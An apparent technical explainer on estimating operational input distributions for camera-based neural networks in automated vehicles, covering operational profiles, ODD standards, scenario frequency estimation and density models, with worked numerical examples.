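# Estimating operational input distributions for high-dimensional sensor and image data

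## What an operational input distribution is and why failure rates depend on it

An operational input distribution is the probability distribution of the inputs that a system receives in actual use. Software engineers call it an operational profile. For a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images, it describes which images the camera will capture, and how often, on the roads, at the hours and in the weather in which people drive the vehicle. Engineers need it because a measured failure rate depends on the mix of inputs as well as on the network. If the mix changes, the rate can change even if the network stays the same.

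The idea is older than deep learning. John Musa, a software manager at Bell Labs in the 1970s, helped to found software reliability engineering, the practice of setting numerical targets for software failures and testing against them. Musa (1996), in *The Operational Profile*, traces the concept to a 1987 textbook that he wrote with Iannino and Okumoto, and points to his 1993 article in IEEE Software, *Operational Profiles in Software Reliability Engineering*, for its wider uses. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, define the profile as a program's inputs and their relative frequencies. Because any serious program has far more input combinations than anyone can test, they proposed choosing test cases in proportion to these frequencies and then applying ordinary statistics. An engineer could then claim, with a stated confidence, that the software has at least a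 0.995 probability of running 1,000 processor hours without failure "in a probabilistically defined environment", a qualification without which the number would mean very little.

Musa's profiles were short tables of operations and their probabilities. In Musa (1999), the table for a call-forwarding service adapted from an AT&T project gives answered voice calls for subscribers without a pager a probability of 0.18, unanswered ones 0.17 and fax calls 0.15, and the remaining rows bring the total to 1. A camera has no such list of operations, so its profile has to be a distribution over everything the sensor might record.

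### The failure rate as an average

Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a manual for suppliers of the European Space Agency, explain software failures in terms of a program's input space, which contains every input the program could ever receive. Faults make the program fail on some of these inputs, called failure points, and the operational profile assigns a probability to every point in the space. The "size" of a fault is the probability that operation selects one of its failure points. The same fault can therefore have different sizes depending on who uses the software and how, so two users of one operating system can experience very different reliability. Sizes also vary enormously between faults. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, cite a 1984 study of conventional software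 in which about a third of the bugs would have taken 5,000 years of normal use to cause a failure.

For a classifier, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, write the failure probability as

$$\lambda = \int I(x)\,p(x)\,dx,$$

where $x$ is an input, $I(x)$ equals 1 if the network misclassifies $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $p(x)$ is the operational profile. In words, $\lambda$ is the average of failures over the inputs, with common inputs counting for more. If the inputs fall into conditions $c$ that do not overlap, the integral becomes a weighted sum, $\lambda = \sum_c P(c)\,\lambda_c$, where $P(c)$ is the share of inputs in condition $c$ and $\lambda_c$ is the failure rate there.

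Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of objects by day, 1% on dry nights and 5% on rainy nights. Two operators run it in different mixes of these conditions.

| Condition | Miss rate | Share, first operator | Contribution | Share, second operator | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% | 60% | 0.06% |
| Dry night | 1% | 9% | 0.09% | 30% | 0.30% |
| Night rain | 5% | 1% | 0.05% | 10% | 0.50% |
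| Total | | 100% | 0.23% | 100% | 0.86% |

The second operator's miss rate is nearly four times the first's, although both use the same detector. Night rain accounts for about a fifth of the first operator's misses and well over half of the second's.

The shares in this table are shares of objects because the miss rates are per object. Exposure, meaning how often a condition occurs, can also be counted per hour or per kilometre, but it must use the same unit as the miss rates. If night takes up 10% of the driving hours but an hour of night driving has half as many objects as an hour of day driving, only about 5% of the objects appear at night.

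In *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, a StickyMinds article for practitioners, Musa argues that business plans and earlier releases usually contain usage figures, and that a profile with errors is far better than none. That seems right for deciding where to focus testing, but less so for stating a failure rate, which can be sensitive to small errors in the share of each condition. Moving one percentage point of the first operator's objects from day to night rain raises the miss rate by 0.049 points, about a fifth of its value, while moving the same point from day to dry night raises it by 0.009. Accurate shares therefore matter most for the conditions where the detector is weak, which are often rare and have little data.

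A test set rarely matches the operational mix unless it is built to. Zhao and colleagues observe that training data is normally balanced across categories so that a network performs acceptably on all of them. A test set balanced in the same way, with a third of its objects from each condition, would give this detector a miss rate of 2.03%, almost nine times the first operator's rate. Zhao and colleagues add that the operational profile can drift after deployment, so a mix that was accurate at launch may become inaccurate.

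### Conditions, parameters and pixels

"Night rain" is a coarse label. Engineers can describe the inputs of a camera system at three levels of detail:

- Operating conditions are broad categories such as day, night, rain or motorway. The operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a system is designed to operate, is usually a list of these and gives no frequencies.
- Scenario parameters are numbers or categories that describe a particular situation, such as the rain rate, the distance to a pedestrian, or the gap when another car cuts in.
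- Pixels or sensor readings are what the network actually receives.

A full description links all of them:

$$p(x) = \sum_c P(c) \int p(\theta \mid c)\; p(x \mid \theta, c)\; d\theta.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the scenario parameters, $p(\theta \mid c)$ for their distribution within a condition, and $p(x \mid \theta, c)$ for the distribution of images that a given situation can produce. Each factor needs its own evidence, since a weather archive may give a good value for $P(c)$ and still leave the other two factors unknown.

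Strigini and Littlewood point out that, for software in general, a list of probabilities for subsets of the input space does not determine the probabilities of individual cases inside each subset. Musa's procedure assumed these missing probabilities. In the call-forwarding example, fax calls received 85 of the 500 test cases (17%), and the testers then chose among the possible variants of a fax call with equal probability. Even if that suits telephone numbers, there is no reason to expect drizzle and downpours to be equally common.

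The assumption can make the totals in the worked example substantially wrong. Suppose the 5% miss rate in night rain came from a test in which 80% of the objects appeared in light rain, where the detector misses 2%, and 20% in heavy rain, where it misses 17%. In a region where heavy rain makes up half of all night rain, the miss rate for night rain is 9.5%. The second operator's total then rises from 0.86% to 1.31%, although night rain still supplies 10% of the objects. The total changes because the 5% rate is an average over the test's mix of light and heavy rain, which nobody had recorded.

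The failure rate also depends on how often conditions occur together, so knowing the frequency of each variable separately is not enough. Suppose 10% of objects appear at night, 10% appear in rain, and daytime rain does not raise the detector's miss rate. The overall miss rate is 0.19% if it never rains at night and 0.59% if all the rain falls at night. The two cases have the same marginal distributions (the separate frequencies of each variable) but different joint distributions (the probabilities of each combination). For this reason, Strigini and Littlewood warn testers not to assume independence. Shukla, Carrington and Strooper's method for deriving the profiles of software components includes the relationships between parameters in the profile.

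The gap between parameters and pixels is wider still. Even when the rain rate, the pedestrian's distance and the headlamp setting are fixed, the camera can return endlessly many images, which differ in the pedestrian's clothing, the reflections on the road, the droplets on the lens, the exposure time and the sensor noise. Any of these differences might determine whether the network fails. A simulator fills in $p(x \mid \theta, c)$ with the distribution of its own renderings, which may not match that of real images. It is possible to go in the other direction, from images to conditions, by counting how many images in a large, reliably labelled operational set show night rain. Zhao and colleagues concede that in practice a sound probability may be available only for a "cell", a small region of similar inputs, and not for each input, which is why some methods estimate failure rates cell by cell.

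The integral for $\lambda$ treats successive inputs as independent draws, but consecutive video frames are strongly dependent. Strigini and Littlewood recommend treating a whole stretch of correlated readings as a single input case. Their example has two variables read over 100 cycles, which gives an input space of 200 dimensions. A colour camera with a million pixels produces three million numbers per frame, so one second of video at 30 frames per second has 90 million dimensions.

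### Density, likelihood and related terms

For a quantity that varies continuously, any exact value has probability zero, so the distribution is a density, meaning probability per unit of length, area or volume. If the density of cut-in gaps is 0.2 per metre around 12 metres, the probability of a gap between 11.95 and 12.05 metres is about 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. An image of 10,000 grey pixels is a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions, and its density is probability per unit of volume in that space. This density depends on the units, so rescaling the pixels from 0–255 to 0–1 multiplies it by 255 to the power 10,000. An image density therefore gives a frequency only when integrated over a region.

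A model's likelihood for an image is the density the model assigns to it. These densities are so large or small that people nearly always report their logarithm.

The simplest way to get a density from data is a kernel density estimate (KDE), which places a small smooth bump on every data point and averages the bumps:

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n h^d} \sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right).$$

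The $x_i$ are the $n$ data points, $d$ is the number of dimensions, $K$ is the shape of the bump (often a bell curve, with total volume 1), and $h$ is the bandwidth, which sets how wide the bumps are. With three recorded gaps of 10, 12 and 13 metres and a bell curve with $h = 1$ metre, the estimate at 12 metres is 0.23 per metre. At 6 metres, a much more dangerous gap that nobody has yet recorded, it is about 0.00004. Doubling the bandwidth lowers the estimate at 12 metres to 0.17 and raises the one at 6 metres to 0.01, more than two hundred times higher. The choice of bandwidth matters little where there is plenty of data, but the estimate mostly reflects that choice where there is none.

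Since KDE works poorly in many dimensions, engineers often apply it in a latent space, a lower-dimensional space into which a network encodes images. An encoder might turn 10,000 pixel values into a code of 32 numbers, ideally so that similar scenes end up close together. KDE then estimates the density of codes rather than images, so it does not separate the many different images that can have the same or nearly the same code.

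An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a distribution other than the one on which the model was trained. Being OOD is different from being rare. If night rain makes up 1% of the training images, a new night-rain image is rare but in-distribution. A network trained only in a dry country and then sold in a wet one will receive OOD inputs every week, so those inputs are common in its operational profile.

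### The set, the sample and the formula

People use "the input distribution" loosely to mean the set of possible inputs, a sample of inputs from operation, or a formula for the density. Having one does not mean having the others, and different tasks require different ones.

Finding what a test collection omits requires a list of possible operating conditions, but not their frequencies. If the list includes tunnels, an engineer can notice that the collection has none without knowing how often vehicles drive through them. Background papers from the National Academies Press state the statistical principle that a description of a population must include infrequent and exceptional cases as well as typical ones. A random sample is a poor substitute for the list because a condition that affects one input in 10,000 has a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000.

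A representative sample of operational inputs is enough to estimate a failure rate. If the first operator draws 100,000 objects independently from operation and runs the detector on them, it should expect about 230 misses, with a standard error of about 15. That puts the miss rate at 0.23%, give or take 0.03 percentage points (two standard errors). The calculation uses neither the number of pixels nor $p(x)$. Musa and Ackerman relied on the same fact when they held that tests chosen strictly at random from the profile should end with the failure level that users later see in the field. The sample can be generated instead of recorded. Strigini and Littlewood list a process that generates inputs, such as a simulation of the environment, as one way to specify a profile, provided that the testers trust it to select cases with the right frequencies.

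A formula becomes useful when the available data has the wrong mix and someone wants to correct it. If the test inputs $x_i$ came from a distribution $q$ and operation follows $p$, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, I(x_i).$$

An early, crude version of this correction is the "test compression factor" in Musa and Ackerman. Their testers removed repetitive cases, so failures occurred faster than they would in use. With a factor of two, they halved the measured failure rate to predict the rate in the field. A finer correction weights each condition separately. For the balanced test set with its misleading 2.03%, the first operator's weights are 2.7 for day, 0.27 for dry night and 0.03 for night rain, which bring the weighted average back to 0.23%.

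Calculating these weights requires only the shares of the three conditions, not a density over images. The weights are correct only if the test images within each condition occur in the same mix as in operation, and the example of light and heavy rain shows how that can fail. Correcting the mix within conditions as well would require the ratio of $p$ to $q$ over parameters, or ultimately over pixels, which is the main reason for wanting a density over images. Even exact weights cannot account for inputs missing from the test set. If it contained no night rain, the estimate for the first operator would omit the misses in that condition and would be 0.18%.

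## Specifying the operating conditions

The list of conditions used to check an automated vehicle's test set for gaps is usually its operational design domain (ODD). SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, gives the standard definition. The definition covers weather, geography and time of day, along with traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. It also applies to individual features of a driving system, so a car with a motorway pilot and an automatic parking function has two ODDs.

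J3016 first appeared in January 2014, and the current edition is the revision of April 2021. Its international counterpart, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is due for revision. Developers use ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), better known as ISO 34503, to write an ODD. Its first edition, published in August 2023, sets requirements for the format and contains a taxonomy of operating conditions. It applies mainly to automation levels 3 and 4, at which the system does all the driving within its ODD.

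Older safety documents often cite PAS 1883, a British specification from 2020 whose own taxonomy fed into ISO 34503. In March 2025, BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) turned PAS 1883 into a guide to applying ISO 34503, so a reference to PAS 1883 needs its year. For machine-readable ODDs, ASAM (2025), an association that standardises formats for vehicle testing, released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD on 3 April 2025. ISO had described OpenODD in 2023 as still in development. OpenODD defines a common data model that lets engineers convert an ODD between a text file, a spreadsheet and ASAM's language for test scenarios.

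### Attributes, ranges and rules

ISO sorts the attributes of an ODD into scenery (roads, junctions, signs and anything else with a fixed location), environmental conditions (weather, airborne particles, illumination and connectivity) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). Developers set a permitted range for each attribute and combine the ranges using inclusions, exclusions and conditional statements. In one of ISO's examples, a vehicle may drive at up to 40 km/h in rain and 70 km/h otherwise. A limit can also include a duration, such as two minutes of heavy rain.

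If a developer lists an attribute in an operational design domain (ODD) without specifying its subattributes, the ODD includes all of them. Listing only "rainfall", for example, includes cloudbursts. If a system can handle only light rain, which ISO's example puts below 2.5 mm/h, its ODD needs to state that limit. Naming a zone likewise includes everything inside it except what the developer explicitly excludes.

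Here is an invented ODD for a vehicle with a pedestrian detector.

| Attribute | Permitted levels | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | Motorway, primary road, local road, car park | Map |
| Light | Day, twilight, night | Height of the sun |
| Rainfall | None, up to 2.5, 2.5–5, 5–10, 10–20 mm/h | Rain sensor on the vehicle |
| Speed | Up to 30, 30–50, 50–80, 80–120 km/h | Wheel speed |
| Road surface | Dry, wet, standing water | Depth of water |
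| Nearest road user within 50 m | None, pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist, car, lorry or bus | Annotator's label |

The six attributes have 4, 3, 5, 4, 3 and 6 levels, which gives 4,320 combinations. Removing the impossible combinations, in which an open road stays dry in the rain, leaves 3,168. The developer then adds two conditional statements. A limit of 80 km/h in rain removes 576 combinations, and a limit of 30 km/h in car parks removes another 450. That leaves 2,142 permitted combinations.

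The 216 remaining combinations that have a pedestrian or cyclist on a motorway should not be deleted. The law bans both, but people walk along motorways after a breakdown, and the detector needs to detect them. The combinations that break the speed limits are possible too. A vehicle travelling at 100 km/h when a shower starts is outside its ODD until it has slowed to 80 km/h, and its camera keeps recording during that time.

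ISO has a separate term, the target operational domain, for the conditions in the place where people will use the system. It describes the relationship between this domain and the ODD inconsistently. In one paragraph the target domain often contains the ODD, in another the ODD generally contains the target domain, and a third allows either. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, complains that ambiguous terms in earlier definitions have caused many misunderstandings, and this inconsistency looks like an example. An operational profile must describe the actual conditions of use, so it needs a probability for being outside the ODD as well as probabilities for the combinations of conditions inside it.

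### One ODD, two sets of frequencies

Suppose an airport coach in a dry region and a delivery van in a wet city both use this system. The table shows how each vehicle's driving time is divided, excluding brief periods outside the ODD.

| Road and weather | Permitted combinations | Coach | Van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, no rain | 216 | 84% | 1% |
| Motorway, rain | 432 | 2% | 1% |
| Primary road, no rain | 216 | 9% | 20% |
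| Primary road, rain | 432 | 1% | 10% |
| Local road, no rain | 216 | 2% | 40% |
| Local road, rain | 432 | 0% | 20% |
| Car park, no rain | 54 | 2% | 5% |
| Car park, rain | 144 | 0% | 3% |
| Total | 2,142 | 100% | 100% |

Both columns satisfy the ODD, although the coach spends 3% of its time in rain and the van 34%. A more detailed ODD would not help to tell them apart, because its inclusions, exclusions and conditions do not specify how often anything occurs.

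Counting combinations does not give the frequencies either. If all 2,142 were equally common, it would rain 67% of the time, because the ODD has four levels for rain and one for its absence. Splitting one of the rain levels in two would raise the figure to 72% without any change in the weather.

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that have a positive probability. An ODD roughly describes the support, but the two can differ. The coach's ODD permits driving on local roads in rain, which the coach never does, and both vehicles will sometimes operate outside their ODDs. Sun's broader complaint, in the doctoral thesis *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* (University of Waterloo), is that existing research does not directly express the ODD in quantitative terms.

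### Why engineers use the ODD anyway

Even though the ODD doesn't give frequencies, it has advantages as a stand-in for the input distribution. A regulator or an insurer can read six rows of attributes and object to one of them, which nobody can do with a density over three million pixel values. The ODD also serves as a reference for testing. ISO wants developers to compare their whole set of test scenarios with the ODD, and to use it to decide whether a scenario lies inside it, outside it or on its boundary.

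The most important advantage of an operational design domain (ODD) is that developers can write it before they collect any data. They can then check the recordings against it to find gaps, such as a lack of driving at twilight.

This works only if the operational design domain stays fixed. ISO allows developers to widen or narrow it during development, so a reviewer should ask for dated versions. Removing twilight after poor test results is legitimate if the vehicle is then prevented from driving at twilight. If only the document changes, the vehicle will encounter the same inputs as before.

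### Features missing from the list

A second weakness of the ODD is that its attributes may not be the ones that affect the network. Aviation engineers had this problem with far simpler inputs than images. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, start from the operating conditions of the whole aircraft and allocate a portion to each layer of the design, down to the machine-learning model. They group the parameters into environmental ones, operational ones such as altitude and pitch, and system health, including sensor failures. Their ODD can also include, where relevant, how often values occur over a period of time, though their worked example has only ranges.

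That example is a component for takeoff, made up of a model and the software around it. The component has to handle airspeeds from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. There is too little takeoff data from below sea level to train on, so the model's own ODD starts at 0 feet, and the surrounding software must keep inputs from lower altitudes from reaching the model. Kaakai and colleagues sort data points into the following categories, described here as they apply to the model.

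| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ODD and correct | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Feasible corner case | Parameters at their limits together, within the intended use | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Infeasible corner case | Limits that cannot reasonably occur together | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there are no runways |
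| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |
| Inlier | Inside the ODD only because of a data error | The same point after a scaling error turns 20,000 ft into 2,000 |
| Novelty | Apparently inside, but outside once a missing parameter is added | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft, with air temperature left out |

Their written definition of a corner case requires at least one parameter to be at its limit, so it would include every edge case, but in all their examples two parameters are at their limits.

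A point's category depends on the layer. Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet is an outlier for the model but a feasible corner case for the component. The category can also depend on the operator. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff, so these "outliers" would be routine for a cargo airline. Unless the design excludes such aircraft, the developers have missed a requirement, and the range in service extends to about Mach 0.5.

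Novelty is the most important category for cameras. Monitoring the ODD's parameters cannot reveal it, because any parameter that did would already belong to the ODD. In the takeoff example, one missing variable, air temperature, is enough to make the model respond incorrectly. A camera image has many more variables that the ODD could be missing. Kaakai and colleagues list brightness, contrast and blur as environmental parameters for optical sensors. Software can compute approximate measures of all three from the image itself, so they are easy to add to a camera's ODD.

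In the SAFECOMP 2024 position paper *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid doubt that adding parameters will solve the problem. People describe a domain through roads, weather and road users, while a network processes arrays of numbers. The network may therefore work well in fog that makes driving hard for a person, yet fail because of something a person would barely notice. In their view, tighter ODDs, more edge cases and more training data will at best fix a few gaps, and may create false confidence.

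They offer two examples. YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, labelled street art on a building as a bus. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an automated test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle, after repeatedly changing its classification of her and losing track of her path. The street art supports their case well, since few people would think of murals when listing operating conditions. The Tempe collision is weaker support. A human-centred list could include "pedestrian pushing a bicycle", so the case may equally show that a list was incomplete. The invented ODD above has the same gap, since it has separate levels for pedestrians and cyclists but none for a pedestrian pushing a bicycle.

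Ryan and McDermid propose that engineers probe the trained network to find the domain in which it actually works, then use the gaps to design monitors and other safeguards. They would retrain only when a gap is dangerous and no better safeguard exists. The paper contains no experiment, and they say they are unsure how feasible the approach is. Someone would have to translate the network's internal representation into terms a safety analyst can use, and each retraining could change the domain again.

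Even if probing works, it shows only where a network fails, which is $I(x)$ in the integral for the failure rate. It does not estimate the input distribution $p(x)$. But it can identify attributes worth adding to the ODD, so that engineers count how often conditions that affect the network's performance occur.

### Linking images to the ODD

A specification of operating conditions is of little use until engineers know which images belong to which conditions. In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, a doctoral proposal from the Technische Universität Ilmenau published in June 2026, Rabe sets out a formal link between the two and models the ODD as a set of scenarios. Each scenario combines the possible movements of the vehicle, those of other road users, and an environment, such as a city street with at least 500 lux of light. Logical constraints remove implausible scenarios,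 such as a car crossing a motorway.

A "support function" then assigns to each scenario $s$ the set $S(s)$ of data items that show it. (The name has nothing to do with the support of a distribution.) An engineer can start from a scenario and find its images, or start from an image and find the scenarios that justify keeping it. Rabe wants to check three properties, which one could write as follows:

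- Completeness: $S(s)$ is not empty for any scenario.
- Sufficient support: every $S(s)$ contains at least some minimum number of items.
- Support distribution: the sizes of the sets $S(s)$ represent the ODD without bias.

Engineers first describe the ODD in plain language, list its dimensions, and write a formal version. They then analyze the dataset, remove unneeded items, and collect missing ones.

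The third property is difficult to apply because an ODD has no frequencies, so a dataset cannot be biased or unbiased with respect to it until someone supplies a frequency table. The second property can also conflict with representativeness. In a random sample of 100,000 images from the van's driving time, about 1,000 would show a motorway in rain. These would be spread over 432 combinations, with an average of two or three images each, far short of a minimum of, say, 100. A dataset with exactly 100 images of every permitted combination meets the minimum, but 67% of its images show rain. Engineers may need both datasets, using the balanced one to find weaknesses and the random sample to estimate the failure rate.

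Removing surplus images risks discarding some that are needed for testing. ISO expects tests outside the operational design domain (ODD) as well as inside it, so images that fall outside should be kept in a separate set. In the abstract, Rabe promises substantially smaller datasets with no loss of performance, but the experiments on three public collections of driving data (KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes) are still to come.

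### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer can start by checking how each attribute is measured. ISO requires an objective measurement for every attribute, yet its taxonomy includes "blurred" lane markings, which two annotators could easily judge differently. The reviewer can test for this by giving two people the same recordings and comparing the levels they assign. Numerical attributes can also be ambiguous if the specification doesn't state where and over how long to measure them. One minute of rain at 30 mm/h followed by nine dry minutes averages 3 mm/h over ten minutes, so the same shower is outside the example ODD on a one-minute average and well inside it on a ten-minute average. BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain* includes detailed examples of how to describe wind and rainfall in space and time.

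Dependencies between attributes are easiest to check in pairs. Six attributes make 15 pairs, and for each one the developer should be able to say whether all combinations are permitted and, if not, whether the missing ones are physically impossible or just excluded by the specification. The difference matters because excluded combinations can still occur in operation. Checking pairs is necessary but not sufficient, because some rules involve three or more attributes.

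For the last check, the reviewer draws a few hundred items at random from the data and tries to give each one a level for every attribute. The example ODD has no level for a horse rider or a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, so the developer must add levels or widen the existing ones. Items from outside the ODD need to be labeled as such, and items with a missing measurement need the label "unknown". If 5% of the images have no rain rate and 1% of the rest have heavy rain, the true share of heavy rain in the dataset could be anywhere from just under 1% to almost 6%.

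## Estimating how often driving scenarios occur

An ODD that permits motorway driving in traffic doesn't specify how often another car will pull into the gap ahead. Engineers estimate this from recorded driving. They define a category of scenario, find its instances in the recordings, and divide the count by the time or distance driven to get a rate. They also describe each instance with a few parameters and fit a joint distribution to those parameters. Erwin de Gelder and his co-workers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, have published worked examples of most of these steps, often using the cut-in, in which a vehicle from the next lane moves in front of the recording car.

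*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) calls for estimates of both the exposure to each scenario category and the probability of each concrete scenario within it. Exposure can be a rate, such as once per hour, which suits brief events like cut-ins. It can also be a share of driving time, such as 1%, which suits lasting conditions like following a lorry.

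### Finding the instances

De Gelder, Manders and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Scenario Mining for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles*, search for cut-ins in two steps. Software first tags every vehicle at every moment with labels such as "changing lane left" or "leader". It then looks for a sequence of tags in which another vehicle becomes the leader while changing lane, and the recording car keeps to its own lane on a motorway. The leader is the nearest vehicle ahead in the recording car's lane, up to a maximum time headway (the time the recording car needs to cover the distance to it). The software detects a lane change when a vehicle crosses the line, then works backwards to find where the sideways movement began.

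That maximum affects both the rate of cut-ins and the distribution of their parameters. Suppose a low maximum gives 4 cut-ins per hour, of which 2% are dangerous, and a higher maximum adds 4 distant, harmless cut-ins per hour. The rate is now 8 per hour and the dangerous share is 1%, so there are still 0.08 dangerous cut-ins per hour. An engineer who combines the rate from one study with the parameter distribution from another that used a different maximum could get the rate of dangerous cut-ins wrong by a factor of two.

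In four hours of driving, the software found 33 of the 36 cut-ins and reported three that had not happened. The total is therefore right, but the mix of cut-ins may be wrong. One missed vehicle was hidden behind another, and the other two came out of the sensors' blind spots beside the car, so they were probably close. If both had gaps under 10 metres and the software found only two other gaps that short, it missed half of the cut-ins with the shortest gaps, which matter most. The detection rate is also uncertain because there were only 36 events, and its exact 95% interval runs from 78% to 98%.

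An engineer should also check how much of the recorded driving the chosen categories leave out. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) proposes measures for this and applies them to over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways. Coverage reached 100% under certain conditions, but this doesn't show that the recordings themselves are complete.

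### From a count to a rate

*Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios* (de Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues, 2021) defines exposure as the expected number of encounters with a scenario per hour. The number of encounters follows a Poisson distribution if one encounter does not change the chance of another, the expected rate is constant, and two encounters cannot begin at the same time. An exact interval for the rate can then be calculated from the count alone.

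Suppose a fleet records 12 cut-ins with a gap below some very short limit in 50,000 km, or 0.24 per 1,000 km. For $n$ events over a distance $T$, the 95% limits are

$$r_{\text{low}} = \frac{\chi^2_{0.025}(2n)}{2T}, \qquad r_{\text{high}} = \frac{\chi^2_{0.975}(2n+2)}{2T},$$

where $\chi^2_q(k)$ is the value below which a chi-squared variable with $k$ degrees of freedom falls with probability $q$. The lower limit corresponds to 6.2 expected events, at which a count of 12 or more would have a probability of only 2.5%. The upper limit corresponds to 21.0, at which 12 or fewer would be equally unlikely. Dividing both by 50 gives 0.12 to 0.42 per 1,000 km. Four times the data with the same rate, 48 events in 200,000 km, would narrow the interval to between 0.18 and 0.32.

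The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful. The four hours above contained 36 cut-ins, or 9.0 per hour, with an interval of 6.3 to 12.5. De Gelder, Hof and colleagues extracted 289 cut-ins from 63 hours, or 4.6 per hour, with an interval of 4.1 to 5.1 (*Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment*, 2022). Both datasets came from a car with three radars and a camera on a prescribed route, mostly on motorways. The intervals do not overlap, so either the traffic or the detection method must have differed.

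A Poisson interval calculated from a few afternoons of driving is too narrow for a claim about a whole year. A better method is to resample entire trips or drivers with replacement, recalculate the rate each time, and take the interval from the spread of the results. In a Poisson distribution, the variance equals the mean. If the variance of the count per trip is three times its mean, the interval should be about 1.7 times as wide as the Poisson interval.

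### What independence does to dangerous combinations

The rate covers all cut-ins, but how dangerous a cut-in is depends on its parameters. The simplest model estimates each parameter's distribution separately and multiplies the results, which assumes the parameters are independent. *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (2017) does this in an analysis of automatic emergency braking, multiplying a probability of 0.19 for a narrow range of initial distances by 0.139 for a narrow range of reaction times to get 0.026. This is correct only if drivers' reaction times are independent of the distance they keep.

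Suppose that 5% of cut-ins have a gap below 10 metres and 5% have a closing speed above 20 km/h. If the two are independent, 0.25% of cut-ins have both, but as with night and rain, the true share could be anything from none to 5%. The table shows the share under a moderate correlation, assuming the dependence has the form of a normal distribution.

| Relationship | Correlation of gap and closing speed | Dangerous combinations per 10,000 cut-ins |
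|---|---|---|
| Drivers leave more room when the car behind is closing fast | +0.5 | 0.6 |
| Independent | 0 | 25 |
| Short gaps tend to come with high closing speeds | −0.5 | 122 |

Assuming independence would overstate the danger by a factor of about 40 in the first case and understate it by a factor of nearly 5 in the last. Careful drivers make the first case more plausible, but hurried lane changes before an exit could produce the last.

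### Modelling the parameters together

A parametric family, such as the multivariate normal distribution, can model dependence between scenario parameters with little data. For four parameters, the normal distribution requires estimates of four means, four variances and six correlations. However, the formula fixes the shape of the tails, and a normal distribution can produce impossible values such as negative gaps between vehicles.

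A copula models the dependence between parameters separately from their marginal distributions. The engineer fits each parameter's distribution on its own, replaces every value with its percentile, and then models how the percentiles vary together. The choice of copula matters most for extreme events. If gap and closing speed have a correlation of −0.5, then under a Gaussian copula about 5% of the cut-ins with the shortest 0.1% of gaps also have a closing speed in the top 0.1%. Under a Student t copula with four degrees of freedom and the same correlation, about a quarter do. A dataset of 3,000 recorded cut-ins contains only about three with gaps that short, far too few to choose between the two copulas.

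KDE does not require choosing a family of distributions. To generate a new scenario, software picks a recorded one at random and adds noise scaled by the bandwidth. This makes the generated scenarios more spread out than the recorded ones. For normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1 and a bandwidth of 0.5, the noise raises the probability of a value more than 4 above the mean from about 3 in 100,000 to 17 in 100,000.

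De Gelder and colleagues (2022) compare several of these models, though not copulas, using the 289 cut-ins and 1,150 events in which the vehicle ahead braked. Each cut-in starts out as 103 numbers: the other vehicle's speed and sideways position at 50 moments, plus the duration, the recording car's initial speed and the initial distance. That is too many for a density estimate, so they use singular value decomposition (SVD) to replace the numbers with combinations ordered by how much of the variation they capture. The first three combinations gave the best results for cut-ins. Braking events start with 53 numbers and needed four combinations.

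To score a model, they generated 10,000 scenarios $G$ from training data $X$ and compared them with held-out data $Z$:

$$M = W(Z,G) + 0.25\,[\,W(Z,G) - W(X,G)\,].$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. The term in brackets penalises models that merely copy the training data. Lower scores are better.

| Parameters | Model | Braking | Cut-in |
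|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | KDE, dependent | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| SVD | KDE, independent | 0.99 | 1.28 |
| SVD | Normal, dependent | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Fixed in advance | KDE, dependent | 2.65 | 1.70 |
| Fixed in advance | KDE, independent | 2.31 | 1.67 |
| Fixed in advance | Normal, independent | 4.76 | 1.69 |

The choice of parameters affected the score more than the choice of density model. For cut-ins, assuming independence scored slightly better than using a joint KDE, but this does not justify assuming that gap and closing speed are independent. The test used SVD combinations, which are linearly uncorrelated by construction, and the joint KDE needed a wide bandwidth because only 231 cut-ins were available for training. The score is also insensitive to rare events. Moving one scenario in a thousand by three standard deviations changes a Wasserstein distance by at most 0.003, yet those scenarios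 could include every collision.

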